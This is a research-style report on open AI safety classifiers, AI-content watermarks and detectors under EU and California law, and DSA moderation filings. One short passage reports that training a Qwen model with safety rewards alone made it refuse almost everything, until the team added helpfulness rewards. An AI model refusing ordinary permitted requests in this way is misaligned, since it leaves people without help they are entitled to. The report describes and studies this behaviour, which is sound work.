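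Alibaba's Qwen3Guard was likewise built on the company's open-weight Qwen3 models. Alibaba released it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (October 2025) gives two technical reasons for building it. Most existing classifiers offered only the labels "safe" and "unsafe", although what counts as unsafe differs between products, so Qwen3Guard adds a "controversial" label that each user can treat as strictly as they like. Existing open classifiers also had to wait for a complete reply, while one version of Qwen3Guard checks each word or fragment as the main model produces it.

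One of the nine categories in the Qwen Team's classifier is "Politically Sensitive Topics", which the team defines as deliberately creating or spreading demonstrably false information about government actions, historical events or public figures. This definition is narrower than the name suggests, but the team tested the category on an in-house dataset, so outsiders cannot easily check how the definition works in practice.

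The largest Qwen3Guard had an F1 score of 88.6 on political prompts, against 19.8 for Llama Guard 3 and 15.3 for the largest ShieldGemma. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and its maximum is 100. On a Chinese translation of a general safety test, the same three scored 88.0, 70.3 and 50.6. The American classifiers had no political category, so the gap on political prompts reflects different rules more than different skill.

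China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, make companies that offer AI services to the Chinese public responsible for what their systems produce, including political content. The Qwen Team does not mention these measures or any other Chinese rule when it explains its motives and safety policy. The rules would give Alibaba a strong reason to build a political filter for its own chatbot, but they do not explain why it released the filter openly, since running it in-house would be enough to comply.

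Alibaba's Qwen Team also used the classifier itself, to reward safe replies while training a small Qwen model. Rewarding safety alone taught the model to refuse almost everything, so the team added rewards for helpfulness and penalties for refusing. A developer that builds such a tool for training has already done most of the work needed to release it.

### How gpt-oss-safeguard works

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard on 29 October 2025, also under Apache 2.0. It comes in two sizes, of about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, and handles only text. A traditional classifier never sees the policy it enforces. People label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe, and the classifier learns to imitate their choices. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a different procedure:

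1. The platform writes a policy in ordinary language, setting out what breaks the rules and what does not.
2. The platform's software sends the model that policy together with the content to judge, which can be a user's post, a chatbot's reply or a whole conversation.
3. The model works through how the policy applies to the content, writing out its reasoning.
4. The model returns a label, and the platform can read the reasoning behind it.
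5. The platform decides what to do with the result, such as deleting the post, passing it to a moderator or leaving it up.

**Illustration (invented forum).** OpenAI suggests that a forum about video games might want to find posts about cheating. Suppose the forum's policy reads: "Posts that offer or ask for cheats break the rules. Complaints about cheaters do not." Players object that cheating in an offline game harms nobody, so the forum adds a sentence: "Cheats for offline single-player games are allowed." A correct reading of each version gives these labels:

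| Post | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| A player asks for a script that gives unlimited gold in an offline game | Breaks the rules | Allowed |
| A player sells software that aims automatically in online matches | Breaks the rules | Breaks the rules |
| A player complains that an opponent used such software | Allowed | Allowed |

The forum changed one sentence, and the new rule applies from the next post it sends to the model, with no change to the model's weights. With a traditional classifier, the forum would have had to relabel its examples of offline cheating and retrain the classifier.

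The forum would still need to test the edit. For example, a script might work in both offline and online games, which neither version of the policy addresses. The model's reasoning may show how it handled such a script, and the forum could then add a sentence to the policy to cover that case. But OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the reasoning can contain invented material that does not reflect the policy the model was supposed to apply, so it is not a reliable record.

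The method is also slow and expensive. In its own products, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the content that the larger model should review. Even so, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power in some of OpenAI's recent launches. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate than the reasoning model, so a platform with stable rules and plenty of data may prefer that older method.

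### Why OpenAI released it, and ROOST's part

OpenAI said it wanted to get feedback from researchers and safety specialists and to make its approach available to anyone. It did not cite a law, although the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models already applied and California had passed SB 53. OpenAI could have counted the release towards its commitments under the Code of Practice, but it had many other ways to meet them.

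Open weights are a more likely reason. In August 2025 OpenAI released the gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models in more than five years, and built the classifier on them. OpenAI could not filter what people did with their own copies, and Meta had been in the same position since it released Llama. This explanation is incomplete because OpenAI's examples of uses for the classifier include a games forum and a site that screens for fake product reviews, neither of which needs to run gpt-oss as a chatbot.

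Those examples reflect the interests of ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a nonprofit that worked with OpenAI for months on the release. McKay's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* describes it as a $27 million organisation serving platforms that cannot get the moderation tools large companies use. ROOST also maintains Osprey, a rules engine that Bluesky and Discord use, and Coop, a console where human moderators review content. For gpt-oss-safeguard, ROOST helped identify what developers needed, tested the model and produced documentation. It also started the ROOST Model Community, where people share open safety models and advice on using them.

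The release gives small platforms a classifier they could not afford to build. OpenAI gets testers, documentation and evidence about how the model handles rules its own staff would not have written. It also gained publicity by unveiling the model with ROOST at the Paris Peace Forum, on a panel with the Nobel laureate Maria Ressa. OpenAI was a founding partner of ROOST, so ROOST's praise for the release is not independent.

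ROOST and OpenAI described the release differently. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* promises access to a moderation model "currently used" in important products. OpenAI calls it an open version of an approach it developed for an internal tool, Safety Reasoner. On OpenAI's test, in which a model must give the right label under several policies at once, Safety Reasoner scored 52.2% and the larger open model scored 46.3%. Because OpenAI kept the stronger tool for itself, it gave up less by releasing the weaker one.

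ROOST also stresses that nobody can withdraw the model. A classifier under an Apache licence stays available without any law to protect it, whereas a company can rewrite or take down a safety framework. OpenAI can still stop improving the classifier.

### Policies for protecting teenagers

gpt-oss-safeguard can apply any policy, but it is of little use to a company that doesn't know what policy to write. On 24 March 2026 OpenAI published six policies about teenagers, written as prompts for the model. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) lists their subjects as graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals and behaviours, dangerous activities and challenges, romantic or violent roleplay, and age-restricted goods and services. Developers can edit or translate the policies, or use them with other reasoning models.

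OpenAI said that even experienced teams struggle to turn a goal such as protecting teenagers into precise rules. It took advice from everyone.ai and from Common Sense Media, an American organisation that campaigns on children and technology. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media said that developers were often "starting from scratch". The release led at least one outside organisation, everyone.ai, to contribute its own policy on risks such as over-reliance on a chatbot.

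OpenAI did not mention any law or lawsuit in the announcement, but it was under pressure from both:

- In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to their son's suicide.
- In September the US Federal Trade Commission ordered OpenAI and six other companies to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions.
- In January 2026 California's SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, took effect. The same month, OpenAI and Common Sense Media agreed to back a joint California ballot measure on AI and children.

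OpenAI's policies fit some of these rules better than others. The UK's Online Safety Act, whose duties on children began in July 2025, covers pornography, serious violence, dangerous stunts and the promotion of eating disorders. Four of OpenAI's six policies deal with similar subjects. SB 243 requires companies to have a protocol for preventing their chatbots from producing content about suicide and self-harm, and to take steps against sexually explicit material for minors. OpenAI's list includes sexual content but has no separate policy on suicide or self-harm. If OpenAI had written the list mainly to answer SB 243 or the parents' lawsuit, which also concerned suicide and self-harm, it would probably have started with those subjects. OpenAI's moderation endpoint already detected self-harm, which may explain the omission.

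The lawsuit explains parental controls and age prediction better than it explains the six policies, because those features changed ChatGPT itself, while the policies are for other companies' products. The policies may still have helped OpenAI show legislators that it took the problem seriously. OpenAI called them a starting point, not a guarantee of safety, and said they did not represent all of its internal policies. Concern about lawsuits could explain this wording, but any company that published an incomplete list would choose similar words.

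### Other releases in 2026

Classifiers that let users write the policy soon became common. By January 2026, NVIDIA was offering Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B, which applies a user's own safety rules. In July, *HaloGuard 1.0* (Sangameswaran, 2026) released an open-weight classifier for several languages.

The French developer Mistral followed on 4 August with Shieldstral, a small classifier for text and images under Apache 2.0. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) explains that the user writes the policy as a yes-or-no question, such as whether an image is safe to show to a minor. The model does not write out its reasoning. The software reads the model's raw scores for "yes" and "no" and converts them into a number between 0 and 1:

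score = e^yes ÷ (e^yes + e^no)

If the raw scores were 2 for "yes" and 0.5 for "no", the result would be 7.39 ÷ (7.39 + 1.65), or about 0.82. A platform could block posts that score above 0.9 and send those between 0.5 and 0.9 to a moderator, so a moderator would review this one.

Mistral released Shieldstral two days after the Commission gained its power to fine developers. On timing alone, this release is the best case for legal pressure, and Mistral had signed the whole Code of Practice. But the Commission could not have fined Mistral for failing to publish a classifier. Mistral's stated reason for the release was that different products need different rules. It also used the announcement to advertise jobs and promote Forge, its platform for training custom models. Mistral had scored poorly in the Transparency Index, so if it wanted to impress the AI Office, it could have started by improving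 its documentation.

Companies that do not sell general-purpose models also contribute classifiers. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) announced in October that PolicyLM had joined the ROOST Model Community. Musubi, a moderation company, designed it to apply a platform's own policy quickly enough for live chat. The community also includes two models from the games platform Roblox, one of which detects personal information. Neither company needed a filter for an open chatbot of its own, so sharing moderation costs is a better explanation for these releases. Roblox also has many child users, and American states have sued it over child safety.

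#### A child-safety classifier with restricted access

OpenAI has not openly released its newest classifier, which estimates whether an uncatalogued image shows child sexual abuse. It offers the classifier for free, but only to organisations it approves. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), these organisations must be able to review flagged images and report them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. The restriction is sensible because offenders with their own copy could test which images the classifier missed.

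Law matters more to OpenAI's classifier release than to any of the other open releases. American law requires online services to report child sexual abuse images they find, but not to search for them. ROOST warns that stricter regulation without better tools could leave only established companies able to comply. OpenAI released the classifier on 16 November 2026, 16 days before the EU banned image generators that lack adequate safeguards against such material. The ban gives developers of image generators a legal reason to want a classifier like this one. In *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, OpenAI itself presented the release as part of its wider work on child safety.

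The model card is more surprising than the classifier it accompanied, because it disclosed results that were likely to attract criticism. The classifier flagged about 61% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 85% to 90% for the other racial groups reported (OpenAI, 2026). *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) argues that fear of criticism or liability had kept other companies from publishing such figures. ROOST's president co-wrote the paper, and ROOST had helped launch the classifier. The argument is still persuasive, because a company concerned only with its image had an obvious reason to leave those figures out.

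### Which explanations fit the releases

| Release | Date | Terms | What it labels | Legal position at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | August 2022 | Free service; weights not released | Text, later also images | AI Act in draft |
| Llama Guard | December 2023 | Llama licence | Text | AI Act under negotiation |
| ShieldGemma | July 2024 | Gemma licence | Text; images from April 2025 | AI Act adopted but not in force |
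| Llama Guard 3 Vision | November 2024 | Llama licence; EU developers apparently excluded | Text and images | AI Act in force; no duties yet for general-purpose models |
| Llama Guard 4 | April 2025 | Same | Text and images | Same |
| Qwen3Guard | October 2025 | Apache 2.0 | Text in up to 119 languages | EU duties in force; Chinese content rules |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | October 2025 | Apache 2.0 | Text, under the user's policy | EU duties in force; SB 53 passed |
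| Shieldstral | August 2026 | Apache 2.0 | Text and images, under the user's policy | EU fines possible; SB 53 in force |
| OpenAI child-abuse image classifier | November 2026 | Free to approved organisations | Images | EU ban on unsafe image generators about to begin |

Meta, Google, Alibaba, OpenAI and Mistral all released open-weight general models before they released open classifiers. OpenAI's history is the most useful comparison because it concerns a single company. While OpenAI was selling access to models on its own servers, it offered a filter that also ran there. It released an open classifier less than three months after it returned to open-weight models. This pattern may also arise because a company comfortable with publishing one set of weights is comfortable with publishing another.

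Direct legal pressure does not explain the releases well. They are spread over four years and do not cluster before a deadline. Two came within about two weeks of an important legal date, but there have been so many of these dates since 2023 that some coincidences are likely. The companies that released classifiers also include both signatories of the Code of Practice (Google, OpenAI and Mistral) and companies that did not sign it (Meta and Alibaba).

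Indirect pressure is more plausible. Platforms must reduce risks under the DSA and the Online Safety Act, and a small platform that cannot build a classifier must get one from someone else. These laws may therefore create more demand for open classifiers than the AI Act does. There is little evidence for this, however, because apart from ROOST's warning about stricter regulation, nobody involved in these releases has publicly linked them to regulation.

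Reputation probably contributed to all of these releases. Google, Alibaba and Mistral each reported that their classifier outperformed rivals, which helps attract researchers and customers. But a company seeking a better reputation could equally publish a paper, make a donation or release some other tool, so this motive does little to explain why these companies chose classifiers.

### What a company's stated reasons can prove

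A release announcement is good evidence of whom a company expected to use a tool, but much weaker evidence of why executives approved the release, because the company chooses which motives to mention. OpenAI's announcement of the teen policies does not mention the law, but it would probably have read the same if the company's lawyers had recommended the policies as a response to litigation.

In one announcement, Meta credited the White House commitments for its cybersecurity tests but gave other reasons for Llama Guard. It could easily have credited the commitments for both, which would have pleased the White House. Since Meta was willing to name outside pressure as a reason for the tests, its not doing so for Llama Guard is modest evidence that the classifier had a different origin from the commitments.

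Companies also seem more willing to blame regulation for what they withhold than to credit it for what they release. Meta blamed regulation when it kept its multimodal models out of the EU, as did Microsoft when it cut back its framework reviews and the owners of Stable Diffusion 2.0 when they retired it. No company credited regulation when making the releases described here, except in documents written specifically for compliance, such as the frameworks for SB 53. Counting stated reasons would therefore tend to overestimate how often regulation suppresses safety tools and underestimate how often it encourages them.

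## Watermarks and detectors, where the law asks for a specific tool

No law requires a developer to publish a safety classifier, but two laws deal directly with marks and detectors. The EU's AI Act requires developers to make synthetic content detectable. California's AI Transparency Act requires them to offer a detector that is free, open to the public and able to accept an uploaded file or a link. If legal pressure explains the release of any safety software, it should explain the release of these tools. Both duties began on 2 August 2026, so a company that marked its output years earlier either had another reason or was planning far ahead.

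### How marks and detectors work

To watermark text, software uses a secret key and the preceding words to split the vocabulary into two halves, usually called green and red, before the model picks each word. It then makes the model more likely to pick a green word. Anyone with the key can count the green words in a passage, and if they make up far more than half, the passage probably came from the model. To watermark images, software either alters the finished picture or adds a pattern to the random noise from which the model builds it.

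With signed metadata, the developer's software writes a record of the image's origin, computes a short code from the image, and signs both with a private key. Anyone can check the signature, and the check fails if someone has altered the image or the record. The main standard comes from an industry consortium, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and companies often call the signed record Content Credentials. But anyone can still delete the record. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, note that social networks often strip metadata automatically to save bandwidth and protect privacy.

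A detector of either kind finds only the marks it was built to read. If it finds none, the picture may be a photograph or come from another company's model.

Watermark detectors also raise false alarms, because human writing sometimes contains many green words by chance.

**Illustration (assumed figures).** An editor checks 10,000 articles of 200 words each. People wrote 9,800 of them and a watermarked model wrote 200. The human articles average 100 green words and the model's average 130, but individual articles vary, so the editor has to choose a cut-off:

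| Green words needed to flag an article | AI articles caught | Human articles flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 117 | 195 of 200 | 96 of 9,800 | 33% |
| 122 | 179 of 200 | 12 of 9,800 | 6% |

With the lower cut-off, the detector wrongly flags only 1% of human articles, but a third of the articles it flags are human-written, because human-written articles far outnumber AI-written ones. The two groups are easier to separate when the texts are longer.

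### Whether the EU requires a free detector

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires synthetic content to be "detectable as artificially generated or manipulated", but it does not mention a detector, a price or public access. Those details are in the voluntary marking code, the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published on 10 June 2026.

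Signatories must provide a free detector for every kind of mark they use, and the general public must have access to it if they may see the content. A company with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very large numbers of requests if the detector is expensive to run, but it must never charge journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, civil society groups or the authorities. Signatories can also limit public access to detectors for plain text, which are less reliable, as long as they let verified experts use them.

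The code also sets a higher standard for marking than most companies had adopted on their own. Images, audio and video normally need both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Plain text can't carry metadata, so a watermark is enough, and very short text needs none. The marks should survive ordinary handling such as cropping, compression, screenshots, and printing and scanning. By 2 February 2027 signatories must make their detectors work together, for instance by adding a public signpost to each image that identifies the right detector. This should spare fact-checkers from having to upload an image to each company's system in turn, a problem described by IPTC, the body behind a common standard for photo metadata.

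The code sets no maximum error rate. Signatories must demonstrate "low error rates", but they test against their own benchmarks until regulators recognise common ones, so either cut-off in the illustration above might pass.

A company that doesn't sign the code could argue that Article 50(2) never mentions a free detector, so it has no duty to offer one. The European Commission says on its web page, which has the same name as the code, that the code adds no obligations to those in the Act. That can be true only if the word "detectable" already implies that people must be able to do the detecting, which is a reasonable reading but not the only one. The potential fine is high enough to discourage companies from testing the argument. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) puts the maximum at the same level that developers of general-purpose models face.

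### California's detection tool

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 942* (2024) left much less to interpretation. It required any company whose generative AI system had more than a million monthly users to offer a free public tool for checking whether an image, video or audio clip came from that system. The tool had to accept a file or a link and be usable from other software. The company also had to embed a hidden disclosure in the system's output, giving the company's name, the system's version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* notes that such a tool is narrower than a general AI detector because it covers only one company's output.

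The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day of a violation counts separately. A company that went a year without a detector would owe about $1.8 million if a court counted one violation a day.

SB 942 was due to take effect on 1 January 2026. In October 2025 the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) delayed it to 2 August 2026, the day the EU's duty began. The shared date simplified matters for companies but made it much harder to tell which law prompted a release.

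California rewrote the duty eight weeks after it began. SB 1000, whose text CalMatters (2026) reproduces, took effect on 30 September 2026. It renamed the detector a "disclosure verification tool" and removed the threshold of a million users. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), companies may now send users to a qualifying third-party tool instead of building their own, and may limit access to prevent malicious use. They also no longer have to offer users the option of a visible label.

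Dropping the threshold also removed a useful comparison. Researchers could have checked whether services just above a million users released detectors while those just below did not, but the law treated the two groups differently only from 2 August to 30 September.

| | EU marking code | California law |
|---|---|---|
| Who must offer a free detector | Signatories that provide generative AI systems | Anyone who makes a generative AI system publicly accessible in the state |
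| Content covered | Images, audio, video and text | Images, audio and video |
| Open to the public | Yes, if the public may see the content; text detectors may be limited to experts | Yes, with reasonable limits for security and misuse |
| Starting date | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 above a million monthly users; 30 September 2026 for the rest |

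The remaining differences between the two laws may still help show which one prompted a release. California's law does not cover marks on text, so a company that begins to watermark text this winter is more likely to be responding to the EU. Neither SB 942 nor AB 853 gave older systems extra time, so a detector released at the start of August for an existing image generator fits California's deadline better than the EU's.

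### Who marked their images in 2025

Rijsbosch and colleagues tested 50 image generators in 2025, before the marking duty took effect. They took the top results for "AI image generation" on Google and in Apple's App Store, then added five of the most downloaded open models and five popular demonstration apps from Hugging Face. With each system they made at least two pictures, one of a PhD student as a neutral request and one that was an obvious deep fake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then checked the company's documentation, any public code and the pictures for evidence of marking.

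Researchers found machine-readable marks in 19 of the 50 systems (38%). Five of those marked only some of their images, so 14 systems (28%) marked them consistently.

| Type of system | Systems with marks |
|---|---|
| Companies running their own model | 8 of 10 |
| Apps built on another company's model through an API | 6 of 15 |
| Open models and apps on Hugging Face | 2 of 10 |
| Apps that did not name the model behind them | 3 of 15 |

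ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Adobe Firefly, Midjourney, Runway, Ideogram, xAI, Stability AI's DreamStudio, Microsoft's Bing Image Creator, Canva and Mistral's Le Chat marked their images. Rijsbosch and colleagues found no machine-readable marks from Freepik, OpenArt, Hotpot, Fotor, Pixlr, GenCraft or WOMBO Dream, among others. Craiyon, which ran its own model, left out the hidden mark but put a visible label on every picture.

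Visible labels were rarer. Nine systems (18%) added them, but five of those let users remove them, in some cases by paying for a subscription, which left four (8%) with a permanent label. Only two of the ten companies running their own model used visible labels. The likely reason is that customers dislike them, since a company that can embed a watermark could easily add a visible label.

The study may have missed some marks. A company can use a watermark that outsiders don't know how to read. Some apps also had no download button, and saving the picture another way could have removed its metadata.

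Even so, the results show how far companies had gone without a legal duty. Twelve of the 19 systems used metadata and eight used invisible watermarks. Gemini was the only one found to have both, and the study did not identify its metadata as the signed C2PA kind. So none of the 50 systems was shown to meet the two-layer standard that the EU's marking code set a year later. The best test of the law's effect is therefore whether developers have added a second layer. Rijsbosch and colleagues published their detection software, so others can repeat the test on the same systems now that the grace period has ended.

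### Releases set against the legal dates

| Date | Release | Legal event |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Adobe attaches Content Credentials to images from Firefly | AI Act under negotiation |
| May 2023 | Microsoft announces Content Credentials for its image generators | |
| August 2023 | Google launches SynthID, an invisible watermark for images | |
| December 2023 | Meta announces an invisible watermark for its image generator | Political agreement on the AI Act |
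| February 2024 | OpenAI adds C2PA metadata to DALL·E 3 images | |
| September 2024 | | California enacts SB 942, due to apply from January 2026 |
| October 2024 | Google publishes the code for its text watermark | |
| May 2025 | Google opens its SynthID Detector website to early testers | |
| October 2025 | | California delays SB 942 to August 2026 |
| November 2025 | Google lets anyone check an image for SynthID in the Gemini app | |
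| August 2026 | | Duties begin in California and, for new systems, in the EU |
| December 2026 | | EU duty extends to older systems |

All five companies announced or introduced marks at least two years before either duty began. Adobe and Microsoft acted before negotiators had agreed on the AI Act. Google launched SynthID about five weeks after it promised the White House that it would develop watermarking or similar systems. Work on SynthID must have begun well before the promise, but the promise may have affected when Google announced it. OpenAI introduced its mark two months after the political agreement on the AI Act, so it may have acted partly in anticipation of the law.

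Companies also have their own reasons to mark images. Rijsbosch and colleagues observe that many of the companies that do also run a search engine, a social network or an image library, and would like to keep track of synthetic images there. Developers may also want to keep their models' output out of future training data, because training on it can make models worse.

These motives give companies more reason to add watermarks than to release detectors publicly. A company can filter its own training data with a private detector, and a public one helps people who want to remove the watermark, since they can keep editing a picture until the detector stops finding it. Meta had not shared the detector for its image generator's watermark when Rijsbosch and colleagues examined the field. If a law has changed what companies release, public watermark detectors are the most likely example.

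Google's record loosely fits that explanation. It marked images for almost two years before it opened a detection website to testers, and it let the general public check images in November 2025, six weeks before SB 942 was originally due to apply. California had postponed the law the month before, but a company that close to launch had little reason to stop. But Google released the feature on the same day as a new image generator, when reassuring people about fake pictures was useful publicity.

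A free public detector for signed metadata existed well before the detector duty. When Rijsbosch and colleagues ran their tests, C2PA's website already let anyone inspect Content Credentials, and they built that checker into their own software. Now that California accepts third-party tools, companies using C2PA may be able to meet the duty by linking to such a site. They would still have trouble with the requirement that the hidden disclosure be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", because metadata alone doesn't meet that standard.

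### Companies that didn't sign the marking code

The European Commission's (2026) list, updated on 18 November 2026, has 103 signatories to the developer part of the marking code. They include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Black Forest Labs, which makes the Flux image models. Meta also signed, after refusing to sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose models. Meta had been planning to watermark its images since 2023, so signing the marking code required less change than committing to file risk reports with the AI Office would have. But Meta did have to commit to providing a public detector.

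Adobe, Midjourney, Stability AI, xAI, Runway, Ideogram and Canva were not on the list. All seven had marked images in the 2025 tests, so a missing signature does not reliably show whether a company marks its output. Article 50(2) still binds them if they offer their systems in the EU, and they may intend to comply in their own way.

### Small services and downloadable models

The larger gap in the 2025 results is between companies that run their own model and those that build on someone else's. The law does less than it could to close this gap, because Article 50(2) applies to finished systems such as apps and websites. A developer that only publishes a model's weights doesn't have to build in a watermark. Whoever turns the model into an app has to add one, and that is often a small company with less money and expertise.

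Stability AI's own app watermarked its pictures, but Rijsbosch and colleagues detected no watermarks in pictures from three versions of Stable Diffusion that they tried through Hugging Face's built-in interface. They argue that a robust watermark is best built into the model itself, so that it reaches every app that uses the model. The EU's marking code encourages this but doesn't require it.

Some small companies admitted they were behind when the duty began. Segmind, which sells access to other developers' models, wrote in *AI content transparency is now enforceable* that its work on marking at the gateway was "in progress, not shipped". One company's admission is weak evidence about the rest, but it fits the pattern in the 2025 results. It also suggests that the law led Segmind to take up marking, whereas the large developers had started years before.

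From 1 January 2027, California's AB 853 will bar sites that offer generative AI systems for download from knowingly providing one that leaves out the required disclosures. From the same day, large social networks will have to detect standard provenance data and show it to users, and they may not knowingly strip it if they can technically avoid doing so. Only two of the ten systems tested on Hugging Face in 2025 marked any of their images. Few developers of open models had added marks without being required to, so a sharp rise in the share of these systems that mark images early in 2027 would be stronger evidence of a law's effect than anything the large companies have released so far.

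## Evidence from platform moderation under the Digital Services Act

Since August 2023, the DSA has required the largest online platforms to disclose how they moderate content, whereas most of the AI laws have applied for only a few months. Researchers have checked more than two billion of the platforms' filings. Meta, Google and Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, run some of these platforms and also develop AI models. Their filings are the best available evidence of how such companies behave when a law requires them to report on safety work in detail.

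### What platforms must disclose

When a platform removes a post, limits its reach or suspends an account, it must send the affected user a statement of reasons. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) lists the required contents. The platform must state what it did, where the restriction applies and for how long, which facts it relied on, and whether it used automated tools. It must also name the law or term of service that the content broke, explain why, and tell the user how to contest the decision.

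Online platforms also send each statement, without personal data, to a public database that the Commission opened on 25 September 2023. In *Automated Transparency*, Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024) found that the database's form had 33 fields about the content. Eight were compulsory, 11 were compulsory in certain cases and eight were optional. The instructions did not make clear whether the other six were compulsory. The form had no field for how to appeal, although the law requires the statement to include that information.

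Transparency reports give totals instead of individual decisions. Companies originally chose their own layouts, but the Commission introduced common templates on 1 July 2025, so the first reports to use them cover the second half of that year. The largest platforms' yearly risk assessments and audits are separate documents.

The database and the transparency reports describe the same moderation, so anyone can compare them. Zornetta (2026) explains that people who call for outside verification assume the reports can guide public policy only if there is a reliable way to check them. Comparing the two is a weaker check than an audit, because a company could leave the same thing out of both.

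### Whether the filings match

*The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) analysed all 353 million statements that eight large social networks filed in the database's first 100 days. TikTok marked 95% of its removals as automated in the database but 45% in its own report, though the two periods only partly overlapped. Facebook and Instagram reported automatically removing 94% and 98% of violating unpaid posts, respectively, but labelled no statements as fully automated. Meta may have called these decisions partly automated because its staff check samples of the software's work.

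X had the most contradictions. It filed 466,000 statements in 100 days but reported about two million moderation actions over a partly overlapping period of 54 days. It reported that software carried out 74% of its actions against accounts, but denied any automation in every statement it filed. X also classed 99.8% of the content as synthetic media and recorded that it had always acted on the day the content appeared, which is implausible without automation.

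Some early errors had innocent explanations. Snapchat filed hundreds of statements crediting "trusted flaggers", outside bodies with official status to report illegal content, before regulators had appointed any. It probably confused them with an internal programme of the same name.

The common templates did not remove the contradictions. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared 630 million statements from the second half of 2025 with the first harmonised reports. The table covers actions that platforms took on their own initiative for breaches of their terms. These actions make up most moderation.

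| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the company's report | Report ÷ database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million | 0.9 |
| YouTube, advertisements | 49.0 million | 48.3 million | 1.0 |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million | 1.1 |
| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million | 1.1 |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million | 1.5 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million | 27 |
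| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.8 million | 29 |
| YouTube, users' content | 0.17 million | 30.0 million | About 180 |
| X | None | 20.9 million | – |

YouTube's two figures for advertisements differ by less than 2%, so a lack of technical ability is unlikely to explain the mismatch in its figures for users' content. Snapchat's statements sometimes exceed its reported actions and sometimes fall short of them. For actions that began with a user's notice of illegal content, it filed 1.76 million statements but reported only 2,961 actions. The researchers suspect that separate teams prepare the two filings or that companies interpret the rules differently, but they cannot tell from the data which figure is right.

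Some platforms also became slower to file statements. By late 2023, X was filing them on the day of each decision. Two years later, its median delay was 31 days, and it filed nothing on 52 days. TikTok's median delay was 18 days, while LinkedIn and Snapchat still filed almost immediately.

### How often platforms gave vague reasons

Kaushal and colleagues examined 131 million statements of reasons that 16 platforms filed over ten days in November 2023. An affected user would learn very little from many of them. Google Shopping, which filed more than half, used the same text to describe the facts of the case 99.5% of the time. TikTok used a single, shorter text in 98.5% of its statements. Facebook and Instagram used only two texts, one of which read "This content was determined to violate terms of use".

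Platforms must also choose a category for each violation. The broadest, "scope of platform service", covers age limits, regional restrictions, banned goods and nudity, among other things. *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) found that the eight social networks used it for an average of 42.7% of statements in the first 100 days and 41.0% about a year later. YouTube and Snapchat cut their use considerably over that period, but Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X increased theirs.

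TikTok, Facebook, Instagram and LinkedIn never filled in any of the optional fields that Tessa and colleagues examined. Platforms also missed errors that a simple check would have caught. For example, TikTok filed about 12,000 statements in one day recording that it had moderated content before anyone published it.

Researchers disagree about how valuable the database is despite these faults. *Big data, small answers* (Groesch, Birrer and colleagues, 2025) concludes that it falls short of its three legal aims: transparency, scrutiny of decisions and monitoring of illegal content. *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025), which studied 439 million statements, is more favourable because the database lets researchers and campaign groups take part in oversight. Both views are reasonable. The records are poor, but they are an improvement because outsiders had almost no records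 of individual decisions before 2023.

### Whether moderation itself changed

ITIF's *EU Should Improve Transparency in the Digital Services Act* (2025) observes that the DSA's transparency rules focus on revealing platforms' existing practices. A platform could meet those rules in full without changing any of its moderation decisions.

An early finding that platforms moderated content much faster after the database opened could be mostly or entirely due to the age of the content sampled. Kaushal and colleagues found that platforms took an average of 458 days to moderate content posted before the opening and 3.9 days for content posted afterwards. The older content could have been online for years, while the newer content could be at most 64 days old when the sample ended.

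The European Parliament elections of June 2024 allow a better test, because several platforms had described special election measures in their risk assessments. Tessa and colleagues analysed 1.58 billion statements from March to October 2024, looking for changes in how much the eight networks moderated and how quickly. Most platforms' activity rose slightly faster just after the vote, but the researchers found no meaningful shift. Of the eight most prominent spikes in moderation, only one clearly concerned elections. It came on 11 September, when LinkedIn, whose risk assessment had said that its users did not come to the site for politics, acted against many comments containing election misinformation, weeks after people had posted them.

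This does not prove that the other platforms did nothing, since some measures, such as preparing staff in advance, produce no statements. The researchers could identify LinkedIn's action only because it chose the specific category for elections, so similar removals filed under a vague category would have gone unnoticed. The study is better evidence that outsiders cannot use the database to check whether platforms keep the promises in their risk assessments.

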